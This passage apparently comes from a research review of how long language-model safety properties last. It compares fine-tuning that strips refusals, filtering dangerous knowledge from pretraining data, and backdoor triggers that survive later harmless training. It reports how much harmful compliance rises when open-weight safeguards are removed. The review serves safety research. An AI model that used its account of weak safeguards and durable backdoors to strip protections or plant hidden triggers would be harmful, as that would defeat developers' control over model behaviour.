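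This is good evidence that pretraining made the behavior more durable, although it is hard to separate the effect of starting earlier from the effect of training on far more text. The model with verdicts in its pretraining data also recognized 91% of harmful replies, compared with 80% for the other version.

The protection depended on the company keeping control of the model. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original fine-tuning examples into the new data and ended the chat template with a token that prompted the model to write a verdict. The company cannot enforce either measure when anyone can download the weights. Without these measures, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from zero to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

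In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by filtering it from the pretraining data. They note that safeguards added in post-training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning. These include training designed to resist tampering, which may simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the model to make it less effective. If a model never learned the dangerous facts, an attacker has to supply them as well as remove the refusals.

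But deciding what to filter can be difficult, as Li and colleagues found in their artificial world of drugs. The table shows how three changes to the pretraining data affected harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning.

| Change to pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Remove direct answers to harmful questions | 43.2% |
| Rewrite those answers as descriptions of dangerous behavior | 62.0% |
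| Remove every mention of a harmful outcome | Close to zero |

The most thorough filtering also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the model lacked information about side effects. These results come from 135-million-parameter models fine-tuned on harmless data, so they do not show how well filtering would withstand an attacker who trained the missing facts back into a model.

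### What lasted, and under which test

The table brings together evidence on five properties. The tests differ too much in strength to rank the properties by durability.

| Property | Later training or change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 harmful examples (Qi) | Most harmful requests received the worst harmfulness rating |
| Style | Pirate replies, then normal ones (*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*) | The style changed, and the backdoor returned when the researchers reversed the change |
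| Skills | Insertion of a backdoor into Qwen3-Coder 30B (Zhan and colleagues) | Success on software tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7% |
| Conditional behavior | 3,000 updates on harmless tasks (Zhan and colleagues) | The trigger still worked 7% to 20% of the time, or up to 74% after deliberate strengthening |
| Missing knowledge | Harmless fine-tuning in an artificial world (Li and colleagues) | Harmful answers stayed rare only when filtering had also removed useful facts |

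The least expected result is that Qwen3-Coder 30B lost most of its success on software tasks when Zhan and colleagues trained in the backdoor, using about 2,300 pairs of examples. After 3,000 updates on successful solutions to similar tasks, its success rate was still only 5.3%. This is surprising because the edit from Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals with little effect on test scores, which might suggest that skills are much harder to remove than refusals. Working as a software agent depends on following a particular format over many steps, so a model may lose this skill even if it still knows how to program.
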